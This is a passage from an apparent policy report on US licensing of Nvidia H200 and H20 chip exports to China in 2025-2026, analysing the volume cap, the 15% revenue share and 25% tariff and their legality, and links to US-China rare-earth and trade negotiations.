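Under the cap, the total performance of a chip model shipped to China and Macau may be no more than half the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The US total includes all shipments from the model's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application.

Suppose that Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American customers since launch:

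- American total: 1,000,000 chips × 15,800 = 15.8 billion
- Half of that: 7.9 billion
- Chips allowed for China: 7.9 billion ÷ 15,800 = 500,000

For a single model the score cancels out, so the limit is half the number of chips sold in the US. If US sales later reach 1.2 million, the limit rises to 600,000 and Nvidia can apply to send another 100,000.

Actual sales were higher than in this example. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that domestic sales of the H200 and MI325X were a little under two million in 2025, which would allow exports of about 890,000 chips. The limit may be higher because the rule also counts chips sold before 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reached a similar figure, which it said was more than twice what Chinese factories would probably make that year.

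Because the cap depends on past sales, it allowed a large volume at once, but it should level off as American customers move from H200s to newer chips. It also prevents Nvidia from selling many units of a chip designed only for China, since the cap is half of American sales and such a chip would have almost none. Unlike Moolenaar's August proposal, the cap does not limit China's total computing power. Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries don't count towards it.

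### Why the chips have to pass through the United States

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports, a term it uses here to include shipments to China from other countries. Transfers between companies within China also remain under that presumption, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

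TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips mainly in Taiwan, but Nvidia cannot use the new policy to send an H200 directly from there to China. It has to bring the chip to the United States for testing, then export it.

BIS gives no separate reason for this distinction, but the testing condition means the chips must pass through the United States, because the lab must test them in US customs territory. This requirement gives officials a chance to check each shipment and excludes resellers in other countries, whose customers are harder to trace, from the easier policy.

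Money is probably a larger part of the explanation. The US government charges its 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States, so it would have nothing to tax if they went straight from Taiwan to China. *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reported that many people saw the lab test as a way to collect the tariff. The test's limits support this view. The H200 is a standard product with published specifications, so a lab is unlikely to find that it is more powerful than Nvidia has stated, and testing the hardware cannot show who will use it.

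BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. Alibaba could therefore get case-by-case review for a data centre in China but not for one in Malaysia.

### BIS's reasoning and the problem of verification

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was acting to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". In its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said that controls should change with technology and that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Lutnick and Sacks had made this argument at greater length for the H20. Neither document explains in any detail how Chinese purchases of H200s would strengthen American companies.

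The rule also set a lower goal than earlier policy. In 2022 Sullivan wanted the United States to keep as large a lead as possible. BIS now said its conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The United States could meet that goal even if its lead shrank considerably.

Critics focused on enforcement. CNAS called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". The subtitle of McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* calls the policy "strategically incoherent" and "unenforceable". IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* was slightly less critical, describing the guidelines as tough but their enforcement as weak.

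The criticism applies more to some conditions than to others. A lab can test a chip, and BIS can check the 50% cap against Nvidia's sales records. It is much harder to confirm who uses a chip inside a Chinese data centre. The exporter depends on the buyer to describe its own screening procedures and name its customers, and the rule also lets the exporter rely on the buyer to verify that cloud users are following the restrictions. BIS said it would "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of what exporters certify, using whatever methods it thought appropriate, but the rule does not provide for inspections in China.

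In 2022, BIS itself made the best argument against relying on such promises when it cited China's fusion of civilian and military industry as a reason to control exports to the whole country. The new conditions depend on distinguishing civilian from military use for each buyer and remote user. BIS did not explain in the rule why this had become easier.

### How licensing went in 2026

The conditions held up sales for the first few weeks. On 3 February the Financial Times reported that exports were waiting for a national-security review, and that Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew whether they would get licences and on what terms. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026) relayed the story and attributed the delay to the State Department.

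By then the administration was willing to license sales to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but Nvidia had not accepted the terms. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, Nvidia objected to conditions including the customer-check requirement as drafted. Nvidia replied that customer checks were not the issue, and that it could not accept terms on behalf of the buyers who would have to follow them. It said the conditions had to be "commercially practical" or customers would turn to foreign suppliers.

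According to the same story, the Commerce Department normally sends a proposed licence and its conditions to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Once they agree, it asks the applicant whether the terms are acceptable, and any changes the applicant suggests go back to the other departments.

At a hearing on 10 February, Lutnick said that the terms were detailed and not negotiable, and that his department had worked them out with the State Department. Nvidia would have to accept them, according to *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls* (Lahiri, 2026). The conditions were evidently strict enough at this stage for Nvidia to resist them, even if officials would have had trouble checking compliance later.

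By mid-May the department had cleared about ten companies to buy the chips. Reuters named Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, either from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn, according to Lokmat Times' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*. Lenovo confirmed it had approval to sell them. If ten companies each bought the maximum, the total would be 750,000 chips, somewhat below the estimates of the 50% cap. Nvidia had not delivered any, because Beijing was by then discouraging Chinese companies from buying them.

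In November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records covering approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. These approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, which bars "military end users" under a separate definition and does not mention the Pentagon's list.

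The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use intermediaries that might be fronts for chip smuggling. If so, the problem of verification extended to the companies handling the sales as well as those using the chips.

The main evidence on how carefully BIS reviewed applications comes from anonymous sources. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said that in some cases he had told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the report.

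If the sources are right, Kessler sometimes overrode the agreement between departments that officials normally seek before issuing a licence. That would be a marked change from February, when a State Department review was holding up the sales and Lutnick was citing that department's role in writing the terms. The report does not establish that Kessler's pressure produced the approvals in the committee's records. Those approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), while The Information's sources were describing the months before November.

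## How did the government's share of the sales work, and was it lawful?

The administration did not publicly name a price when it promised Nvidia its H20 licences in July 2025. By 11 August, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales in China in exchange for the licences, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump's Unconstitutional Demand to Chipmakers to Fork Over Profits to Uncle Sam*. The deal covered the two chips that officials had blocked in April, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. For the H200, Trump raised the share to 25% and collected it as an import tariff. Lawyers have disputed both charges, on partly different grounds.

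### The 15% arrangement

Trump said he asked Huang for 20% and Huang talked him down to 15%. He said that if he was going to allow the sales, he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something". In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) takes this remark as proof that the payment had nothing to do with security. Dong, a former litigator at a legal advocacy group, argues that both charges are illegal.

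Nvidia's description was more guarded. On its earnings call of 27 August, Kress said that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15%, but that the government "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement", Fortune (2025) reported. As of May 2026 the government still had not published one, so outsiders had no official text showing when the money was due, how the companies should count the revenue or what would happen if they didn't pay.

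AMD told investors in November 2025 that it had received some licences for the MI308. It said sales would depend on customer demand, China's import rules and its ability to get licences, but did not list a payment to the government as a factor.

Analysts expected the arrangement to bring in billions of dollars, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China*. If Nvidia had sold the $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that Kress thought possible in a single quarter, the government's 15% share would have been $300 million to $750 million. But Chinese customers bought very few. Nvidia had earned only about $60 million in revenue under the August licences by late January 2026, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, and 15% of that is $9 million. Nvidia did not mention a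 payment there, so the government may have received less than $9 million from the company, or nothing.

### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on goods "exported from any State". In the Supreme Court's reading, the ban covers services closely tied to exporting as well as the goods themselves. The Court has struck down taxes on marine insurance for exports and on export bills of lading, the shipping documents that accompany a cargo.

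Fortune (2025) cited two modern cases that the government would have to overcome. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), IBM challenged a federal tax on insurance for goods it was sending abroad. The government argued that the tax did not single out exports because it also applied to other insurance. The Court ruled for IBM, holding that Congress may not tax goods in export transit, even if it taxes other goods in the same way.

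*United States v. United States Shoe* (1998) concerned a harbour maintenance charge, which exporters paid as a percentage of their cargo's value. The government defended it as a user fee, a payment for a service, which the Export Clause allows. The Court decided that it was a tax, because the value of a cargo does not reliably show how much its owner uses the harbour.

A court following these cases would ask whether the charge falls on exports, or on something closely tied to exporting, rather than on business in general. A company that mainly exports still owes ordinary income tax, for example. If the charge does fall on exports, the court would uphold it only if the government showed that it was a user fee and that the amount roughly matched the service provided.

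The 15% arrangement is legally weak on both points because it applied only to licensed sales to China and the amount depended on the value of those sales. Nvidia would owe $1.5 million on a $10 million order and $150 million on a $1 billion order, even though BIS might do much the same work on each licence. Erik Jensen, who teaches law at Case Western Reserve University and has researched the clause's history, knew of nothing like it, he told Fortune (2025).

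The government's best reply is that the Export Clause might not cover H20 sales. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia can ship them to China without bringing them to the United States, so they are arguably not "exported from any State". Dong acknowledges that some cases support this reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

Clark Packard of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised another possible defence in Reason (2025), that the clause restricts only Congress and the president was imposing this charge. As Packard recognised, that defence creates a worse problem for the government, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. It is hard to see what other power the president was using.

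### The ban on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which BIS issues export licences, says that "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The objection that the 15% arrangement breaks this rule is harder to answer than the constitutional objection, because the rule applies wherever the chips are shipped from and whether or not the payment counts as a tax.

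The ban would achieve very little if the government could avoid it by arguing that the companies owed the money on later sales and not on their applications. Officials could then charge any sum they liked by collecting it after they had granted the licence.

Getting a court to hear the argument is also difficult, because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the usual form of judicial review. Dong argues that judges can still step in when an agency plainly breaks a specific and mandatory prohibition, and that the fee ban is one. Plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS failed to identify such a prohibition.

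Dong also argues that the 15% was a tax Congress had never authorised. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a service, which Congress had let agencies charge, from charges that raise general revenue. Trump's remark about paying "us as a country" suggests that he wanted revenue.

### Whether consent makes the payment lawful

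Because Nvidia and AMD accepted the deal, the administration could present the money as a voluntary payment or as a payment under a contract. According to the Tax Policy Center, the administration seemed inclined to describe the government as a kind of business partner.

The argument that the companies consented is legally weak. The Volokh Conspiracy's *My New Bulwark Article on Trump's Unconstitutional Export Tax* (2025) points out that if consent were enough, officials could demand extra taxes in return for protecting someone from criminals or a foreign attack. The payment was also voluntary only in a narrow sense, since a company that refused risked losing the Chinese market again. In practice, though, consent gave the administration a good deal of protection from lawsuits, because the companies with the clearest right to sue had agreed to pay.

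### How the H200 tariff works

On 14 January 2026, the day after BIS issued its H200 rule, Trump signed a proclamation titled *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security. An H200 sold to China now goes through four steps:

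1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. The importer brings it into the United States and pays a duty of 25% of its declared value.
3. An American laboratory tests it, as the licence conditions require.
4. Nvidia exports it to the approved customer in China.

An importer that re-exports goods can often claim back most of the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules this out, so the government keeps the duty when the chip leaves the country.

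American buyers pay little or nothing in duty. The duty does not apply to chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, civilian industry or the public sector, and the commerce secretary can exempt other uses. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the duty would apply to any chip that stays in the country (*Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026).

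Under this design, the administration can now cite a statute, Section 232, which it could not do in August. In 1976 the Supreme Court accepted that a president could use Section 232 to charge fees on imports. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not authorise tariffs, but noted that Section 232 does authorise duties.

The government also collects the money when the chips enter the United States, and the Export Clause does not forbid import duties. The duty does not correspond exactly to exports to China, since it would exclude a chip made in the United States and sold to China but apply to a foreign chip imported for a use that isn't exempt. The payment is also no longer formally part of the licensing process. ArentFox Schiff suggested that this may have been a way to take the 25% without breaking ECRA's ban on fees.

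### The remaining doubts

The administration's best defence of the 15% arrangement was that the chips did not leave from American soil. It gave up that defence by routing the H200 through the United States. The Export Clause plainly covers the H200's shipment from there to China, so the dispute is now over whether the duty counts as a tax on that shipment.

Courts look at how a tax works in practice as well as at its name. In *Thames & Mersey* (1915), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on marine insurance for exports because insuring the voyage was an integral part of exporting. The H200's stop in the United States could also be an integral part of exporting. Nvidia has to bring the chips in for testing to get the easier licence review, and the duty applies to them only because they are going abroad again. Trump himself connected the duty to the exports when he said that "the United States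 is getting 25 percent of the chips" by value. The administration does not seem to have defended the duty as a user fee, and a charge based on a percentage of the chip's value would be hard to defend that way.

The use of Section 232 is also open to challenge. The commerce secretary found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips and fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. But the duty falls on chips that are about to leave the country and exempts nearly all of those that Americans will depend on. The timing is also awkward, because the secretary delivered his report on 22 December, two weeks after Trump had announced the 25% share. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service wrote that the government might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law allows it to impose tariffs to adjust imports.

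Supporters can reply that the duty encourages chip companies to manufacture in the United States, since chips made there could be sold to China without it. That incentive is real, but it applies mainly to chips for Chinese customers and would do little directly to supply American customers. Judges have also traditionally given presidents some leeway under tariff laws, though the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which required judges to interpret statutes for themselves, may have reduced it.

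ECRA's fee ban still applies to any charge "in connection with" an application, and those words may be broad enough to cover a tariff imposed under another law. The administration issued the licence rule and the tariff a day apart, and Covington (2026) described the specifications of the chips they cover as "similar, but not identical". Trump also linked the tariff to his earlier promise of 25% of the revenue, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban, so it is hard to predict how judges would read it.

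| | 15% arrangement | 25% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | H20, MI308 | H200, MI325X and similar |
| Charged on | Revenue from licensed sales | Declared value at import |
| Published legal basis | None | Proclamation under Section 232 |
| Best defence | H20s need not pass through the United States | Section 232 authorises import duties |
| Main weakness | ECRA's ban on licence fees | The duty falls almost entirely on exports |

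Congress could cure some of these problems by amending Section 232 or ECRA. It could not authorise a charge that violates the Export Clause.

### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means showing that the government's action causes it a specific injury that a ruling would remedy. Nvidia and AMD could easily show this, but they have little reason to sue, because the government might respond to a defeat by refusing the licences.

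Dong argues that many others could sue. On Dong's theory, Trump granted the licences only because of the payments, so anyone harmed by the licences can attribute that harm to the payments. Huawei now has to compete with Nvidia for Chinese customers. American cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese firms could lose that business, and American chip buyers may face delays or higher prices.

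Even a successful legal challenge to the charge might leave Huawei facing the same competition as before, because a court could strike down the charge and leave the licences in place, or officials could issue new licences without a charge.

State governments avoid this problem because the charge itself costs them money. Most states tax a company according to this formula:

State tax = tax rate × net income × share of sales made in the state

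Suppose Nvidia pays $100 million in duty and cannot pass it on to customers. A state with an 8% tax rate and 10% of Nvidia's sales would lose $100 million × 10% × 8% = $800,000 in tax revenue. The Supreme Court has accepted the loss of specific tax revenue as an injury, though a state would have to show that Nvidia had absorbed the cost. The claim that nobody has standing is therefore too strong, but the companies with the clearest case don't want to sue.

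Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that ECRA prohibits the payments. They sought access to the company's records, not an order ending the arrangement.

### What the tariff might have raised

Nvidia had still earned nothing from H200 sales to China by late April 2026, three months after the tariff took effect. Sales picked up later in the year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the declared import value equalled the revenue, the duty would be:

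$2.4 billion × 25% = $600 million

That is more than 60 times the $9 million that Nvidia would have owed on its H20 sales, but it is an estimate and not a recorded payment. The true amount could be lower for several reasons:

- **Prices that include the duty:** If Nvidia added the full duty to its prices, the chips' value before duty was $2.4 billion ÷ 1.25 = $1.92 billion, and the duty was $480 million.
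- **A lower declared value:** An importer declares a value when the chips enter the country, and this may be less than the Chinese customer eventually pays. As an extreme case, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter. If that margin applied to these chips and the importer declared only their production cost, the value would be about $600 million and the duty about $150 million.
- **Other chips in the total:** Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, describes the sales as licensed Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H20. H20s sent straight from Taiwan would not pay the tariff.

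Timing could move the figure in either direction, because Nvidia may have imported some of the chips in an earlier quarter or imported others that it had not yet sold.

### The price of a security control

The policy objection to both charges is that a payment does not make a chip safer. If Chinese access to the H20 was dangerous, a 15% payment from Nvidia would not reduce the danger, and if access was harmless, the government had no security reason to require a licence and so nothing to charge for. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, argued that such decisions should rest on "the best national security analysis available" and that mixing in revenue was a bad mistake.

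Bessent answered that these chips raised no national-security concerns. That explains why the administration was willing to allow H20 sales, but not why Nvidia still needed a licence or had to pay for one. It also contradicts the reason officials had given for blocking the chip in April, which was the risk of its use in supercomputers.

The same answer would not work for the H200, because BIS attached security conditions to its sale. The administration's position there is more coherent, at least on paper, because the licence conditions deal with the risk from China while the tariff is supposed to reduce American dependence on foreign chips. But Trump announced the permission and the 25% together as one deal, before he had received the report on that dependence.

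A charge could make sense as security policy if the risk were modest and rose with the number of chips sold, since a higher price would discourage some sales. Officials did not make this argument, and Trump said he had arrived at the 15% figure by haggling.

The payments also give the government a financial reason to approve sales. The sums were small by federal standards, but in August 2025 Bessent was already presenting the 15% arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

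## What did China give in return?

China promised the United States easier access to rare earths, large purchases of farm goods and an end to various retaliatory measures. In exchange, the United States cut tariffs and withdrew or suspended several export controls. It is less clear whether AI chips were part of this deal. Three American officials said in July 2025 that the H20 chip had been part of the trade talks, but China did not confirm this, and the terms the two governments published that year do not mention the chip.

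### Why rare earths gave Beijing leverage

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in phones, electric vehicles and weapons, often in magnets. China dominates their production and has a virtual monopoly on refining them (Chen, Potkin, Freifeld and colleagues, *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved*, 2025). In April 2025, China retaliated against Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals. The shortages that followed threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026).

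A carmaker can't finish its cars without magnets, however little they cost, so a shortage could stop its assembly line as soon as its stocks ran out. It can't quickly buy them elsewhere either. According to CSIS's *London Calling*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, new mines and refineries can take a long time to develop and the expertise is concentrated in China, so building up other supplies may take longer than many policymakers would like. American chip controls put pressure on China more slowly than a magnet shortage would on the US, holding back Chinese AI companies over several years.

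Licensing was also useful in bargaining because Beijing could tighten or loosen the supply by changing how fast its officials processed applications, without announcing a new policy each time. By mid-June, tens of thousands of applications were pending.

### Geneva and London, May and June 2025

When negotiators met in Geneva in May, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%. They agreed to remove most of the increases. Each side suspended 24 percentage points of its new tariffs for 90 days and kept 10, according to Xinhua's *Joint Statement on China-U.S. Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025). China also promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken since 2 April.

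The statement contains no reference to chips or rare earths. It also contains no American promise on non-tariff measures, so the H20 block of 9 April stayed in place. Bessent later said he had used the block as a bargaining chip in Geneva, but if so, he did not give it up there.

The two sides began disputing the deal almost at once. American officials thought that China had promised to lift its rare-earth licensing requirements. Chinese officials replied that the licences dealt with the metals' possible military uses and did not break the agreement. They also complained that Washington had issued new guidance restricting the use of Huawei's chips around the world, including in China.

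The Trump administration then imposed controls on several things that China needed, including ethane, jet engines for Chinese-made aircraft and chip design software. The software controls could have done serious damage. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together had more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to InnovationAus' *US lifts chip design software curbs on China*. A source familiar with discussions inside the US government said that officials had "escalated to de-escalate", adding restrictions so that they could offer to remove them.

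The two sides met again in London on 9 and 10 June. China agreed to speed up licences for American manufacturers outside the defence industry and to set up a "green channel" for trusted companies. Chen and colleagues reported that each licence would last only six months. CSIS saw the decision to speed up licences rather than abolish them as a sign that China was growing more confident in this kind of pressure.

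Both governments described this as an exchange. Lutnick said the United States would "take down our countermeasures" in return for rare earths, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. China's commerce ministry said it would review and approve applications for controlled goods while Washington cancelled its restrictions, according to S&P Global's *China, US establish trade framework for 'controlled item' exports* (2025). On 2 July the software companies announced they were restoring access for Chinese customers, and the administration lifted its licensing requirement for ethane.

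The software curbs are therefore a well-documented case of the United States trading an export control for rare earths. But the administration had imposed them only weeks earlier, because the rare earths were not arriving, so in lifting them it gave up little that the country had held in the spring.

### Was the H20 part of the magnet deal?

Lutnick told Reuters on 15 July, the day after Nvidia announced that it expected licences, that the chip sales were part of a trade agreement with China: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," according to Malay Mail (2025). He also told CNBC that "we told them that we would start to resell them", referring to the Chinese, as quoted in NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). If he was right, American negotiators had promised Beijing that sales would resume before Nvidia made its announcement.

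Bessent's account is less consistent. In June he denied that the administration was trading chips for rare earths. In July he told Bloomberg that the block on H20 exports had been a negotiating chip "that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily. He added that the two governments had "settled" tariffs and export controls and could move on to other matters.

China did not acknowledge any such bargain. When reporters asked about the H20 on 15 July, a foreign ministry spokesperson criticised the United States for politicising technology and trade, and did not mention magnets.

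Chinese negotiators may have wanted a larger trade than the one Lutnick described. Two people briefed on the London talks told Chen and colleagues at Reuters that the Chinese side appeared to link American curbs on the most advanced AI chips to magnets for military use. American suppliers needed these magnets, some of them made with the rare earth samarium, for fighter jets and missiles. Beijing did not agree to release them. Lutnick's exchange involved the H20, which was far from the most advanced chip, and the magnets in the London deal, which were for civilian factories.

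The source who spoke of escalating to de-escalate also expected many of the restrictions to disappear until the two countries were back to "where we were at in Feb/March", before the H20 block. American officials could have told China that the H20 would become available again as part of this general return, without asking for anything specific in exchange. This would fit most of these accounts and make Bessent's remark that the decision was part of a "mosaic" fairly accurate.

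On this reading, the US offered the H20 as an extra incentive. Neither Lutnick nor Bessent identified any rare-earth shipment that China had held back until it got the chip, and China had promised to issue licences faster a month before Nvidia received its assurance. The chip was not a very effective incentive, since Chinese regulators were soon discouraging companies from buying it.

Some observers expected more at the time. The reversal prompted talk of a wider settlement between the two countries, as the title of Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) indicates, but another round of threats followed.

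### October's controls and the Busan truce

In August the two governments extended the tariff suspension they had agreed to in Geneva. On 29 September the United States announced the affiliates rule, also called the 50% rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. One aim was to stop Huawei and others from buying through affiliates that were not on the list, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China’s Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025).

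On 9 October China announced much wider export controls of its own, which were to apply worldwide to products containing even traces of certain rare earths.

Negotiators worked out a truce in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi confirmed it in Busan on 30 October. According to the Chinese commerce ministry's list of results, in Xinhua's *China unveils outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade talks in Kuala Lumpur* (2025), the United States would suspend the affiliates rule and China would suspend its October controls, each for a year. Both would also suspend their measures against each other's shipping industries.

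Much of the Busan truce consisted of withdrawing recent threats. The US affiliates rule was a month old, and China's October controls were three weeks old. The soybean purchases and tariff cuts went further, although American farmers had lost much of their Chinese market in the same trade war.

The American list of terms, published in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), is longer. China would buy at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years, or 87 million in all. It would also suspend its retaliatory tariffs, restrict shipments of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would cut the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl by 10 percentage points and keep its higher "reciprocal" tariffs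 suspended until November 2026.

The two governments disagreed about how much China had conceded on rare earths. The White House said that China would issue general licences for American users, amounting to the "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023. China's list of concessions covered only the October measures. No joint text settled the point, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, described the status of the April controls as ambiguous. China formally suspended the October controls on 7 November, but the April licensing, which had caused the shortages, continued in some form.

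### What the leaders said about chips

After talks with Xi, Trump told reporters that the two had discussed chips and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying some, but not Blackwell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025). His account in Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025) suggests that he was not offering Xi a concession in return for something else. He recalled telling Xi that the purchases were "really between you and Nvidia", with the United States as "the arbitrator or the referee".

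The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the meeting, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), does not mention chips. It mentions artificial intelligence once, as a possible area of cooperation along with fighting money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House's list of American actions also omits AI chip licences.

China's silence is fairly good evidence that it did not obtain a chip concession in Busan. Its commerce ministry publicised the suspension of the affiliates rule, which is also an export control, so it had no general objection to discussing such measures. The silence is weaker evidence about the H20 in July, because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and had little reason to present access to an American one as an achievement.

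Trump approved H200 exports to China less than six weeks after he met Xi in Busan. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford University's DigiChina, lists both that approval and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls as steps that reduced tensions between the two countries. A direct exchange is unlikely, because China had suspended the October controls a month before Trump's announcement. He may still have hoped that the approval would help preserve the truce, but his announcement included no concession from China, only a payment from Nvidia.

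### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The meetings produced more purchase agreements and new committees but no announced deal on chips.

In Beijing, China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year from 2026 to 2028, on top of the soybeans. Total American farm exports to China fell 65.7% to $8.4 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *China to buy at least $17 billion in US agricultural products annually* (2026). That implies about $24.5 billion in 2024. China was therefore promising to restore trade that had collapsed during the tariff war, and possibly to expand it somewhat.

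China said that the United States would guarantee enough jet engines and parts in return for the Boeing order, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Washington had restricted jet engines, among other goods, in the spring of 2025. So Beijing was willing to say openly that it wanted American technology when it had bargained for it.

It made no such statement about AI chips. Greer, the US trade representative, said that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The omission was unlikely to be an oversight, since Huang had joined the American delegation at the last minute and sales of the H200 were at an impasse. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed it partly to Beijing, which felt less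 need for relief as it pushed for self-sufficiency.

The governments again gave different accounts of rare earths. The White House said China would address American concerns about shortages and about restrictions on sales of processing equipment. China's commerce ministry said its controls were lawful and that it was still reviewing applications, according to Michigan Public and China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. A year after the London talks, American buyers still had to apply for licences.

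The May summit also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to handle disputes. By November, the year's agreements included a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of trade, though the Board of Trade first met only on 13 November, by video, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

On 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027, two months longer than planned. He said China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). In a Chinese account relayed by Yonhap's *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026), Xi spoke of a new trade arrangement that would benefit industries in both countries. Trump said "our farmers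 are going to be happy" but gave no details. Holland and Brunnstrom's *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (2026) reports his remark and says that differences over trade and AI remained unresolved.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of it did not mention the truce, farm purchases, rare earths or chip controls, according to a Reuters analysis in AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A new American rule that further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the same day.

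### What each side delivered

The table sets out the main promises and their results by late November 2026.

| Promise | Terms | Result | Link to AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | |
| Rare-earth shipments | Faster licences (London); general licences for American users (White House account of Busan) | Shipments far below the levels before the trade war escalated | Lutnick and Bessent tied the H20 to them; China did not confirm it |
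| October 2025 rare-earth controls | One-year suspension | Suspended in November 2025; truce extended to January 2027 | None stated; China paired them with the affiliates rule |
| Soybeans | 12 million tonnes in late 2025, then 25 million a year to 2028 | On track for 2026 | None stated |
| Other farm goods | At least $17 billion a year, 2026 to 2028 | Only a fraction bought in 2026 | None stated |
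| Retaliatory tariffs and other countermeasures | Suspension or removal | Truce still in force | None stated |
| Boeing aircraft | 200 | Purchase confirmed by both governments | None stated; China paired them with jet engines |
| **United States** | | | |
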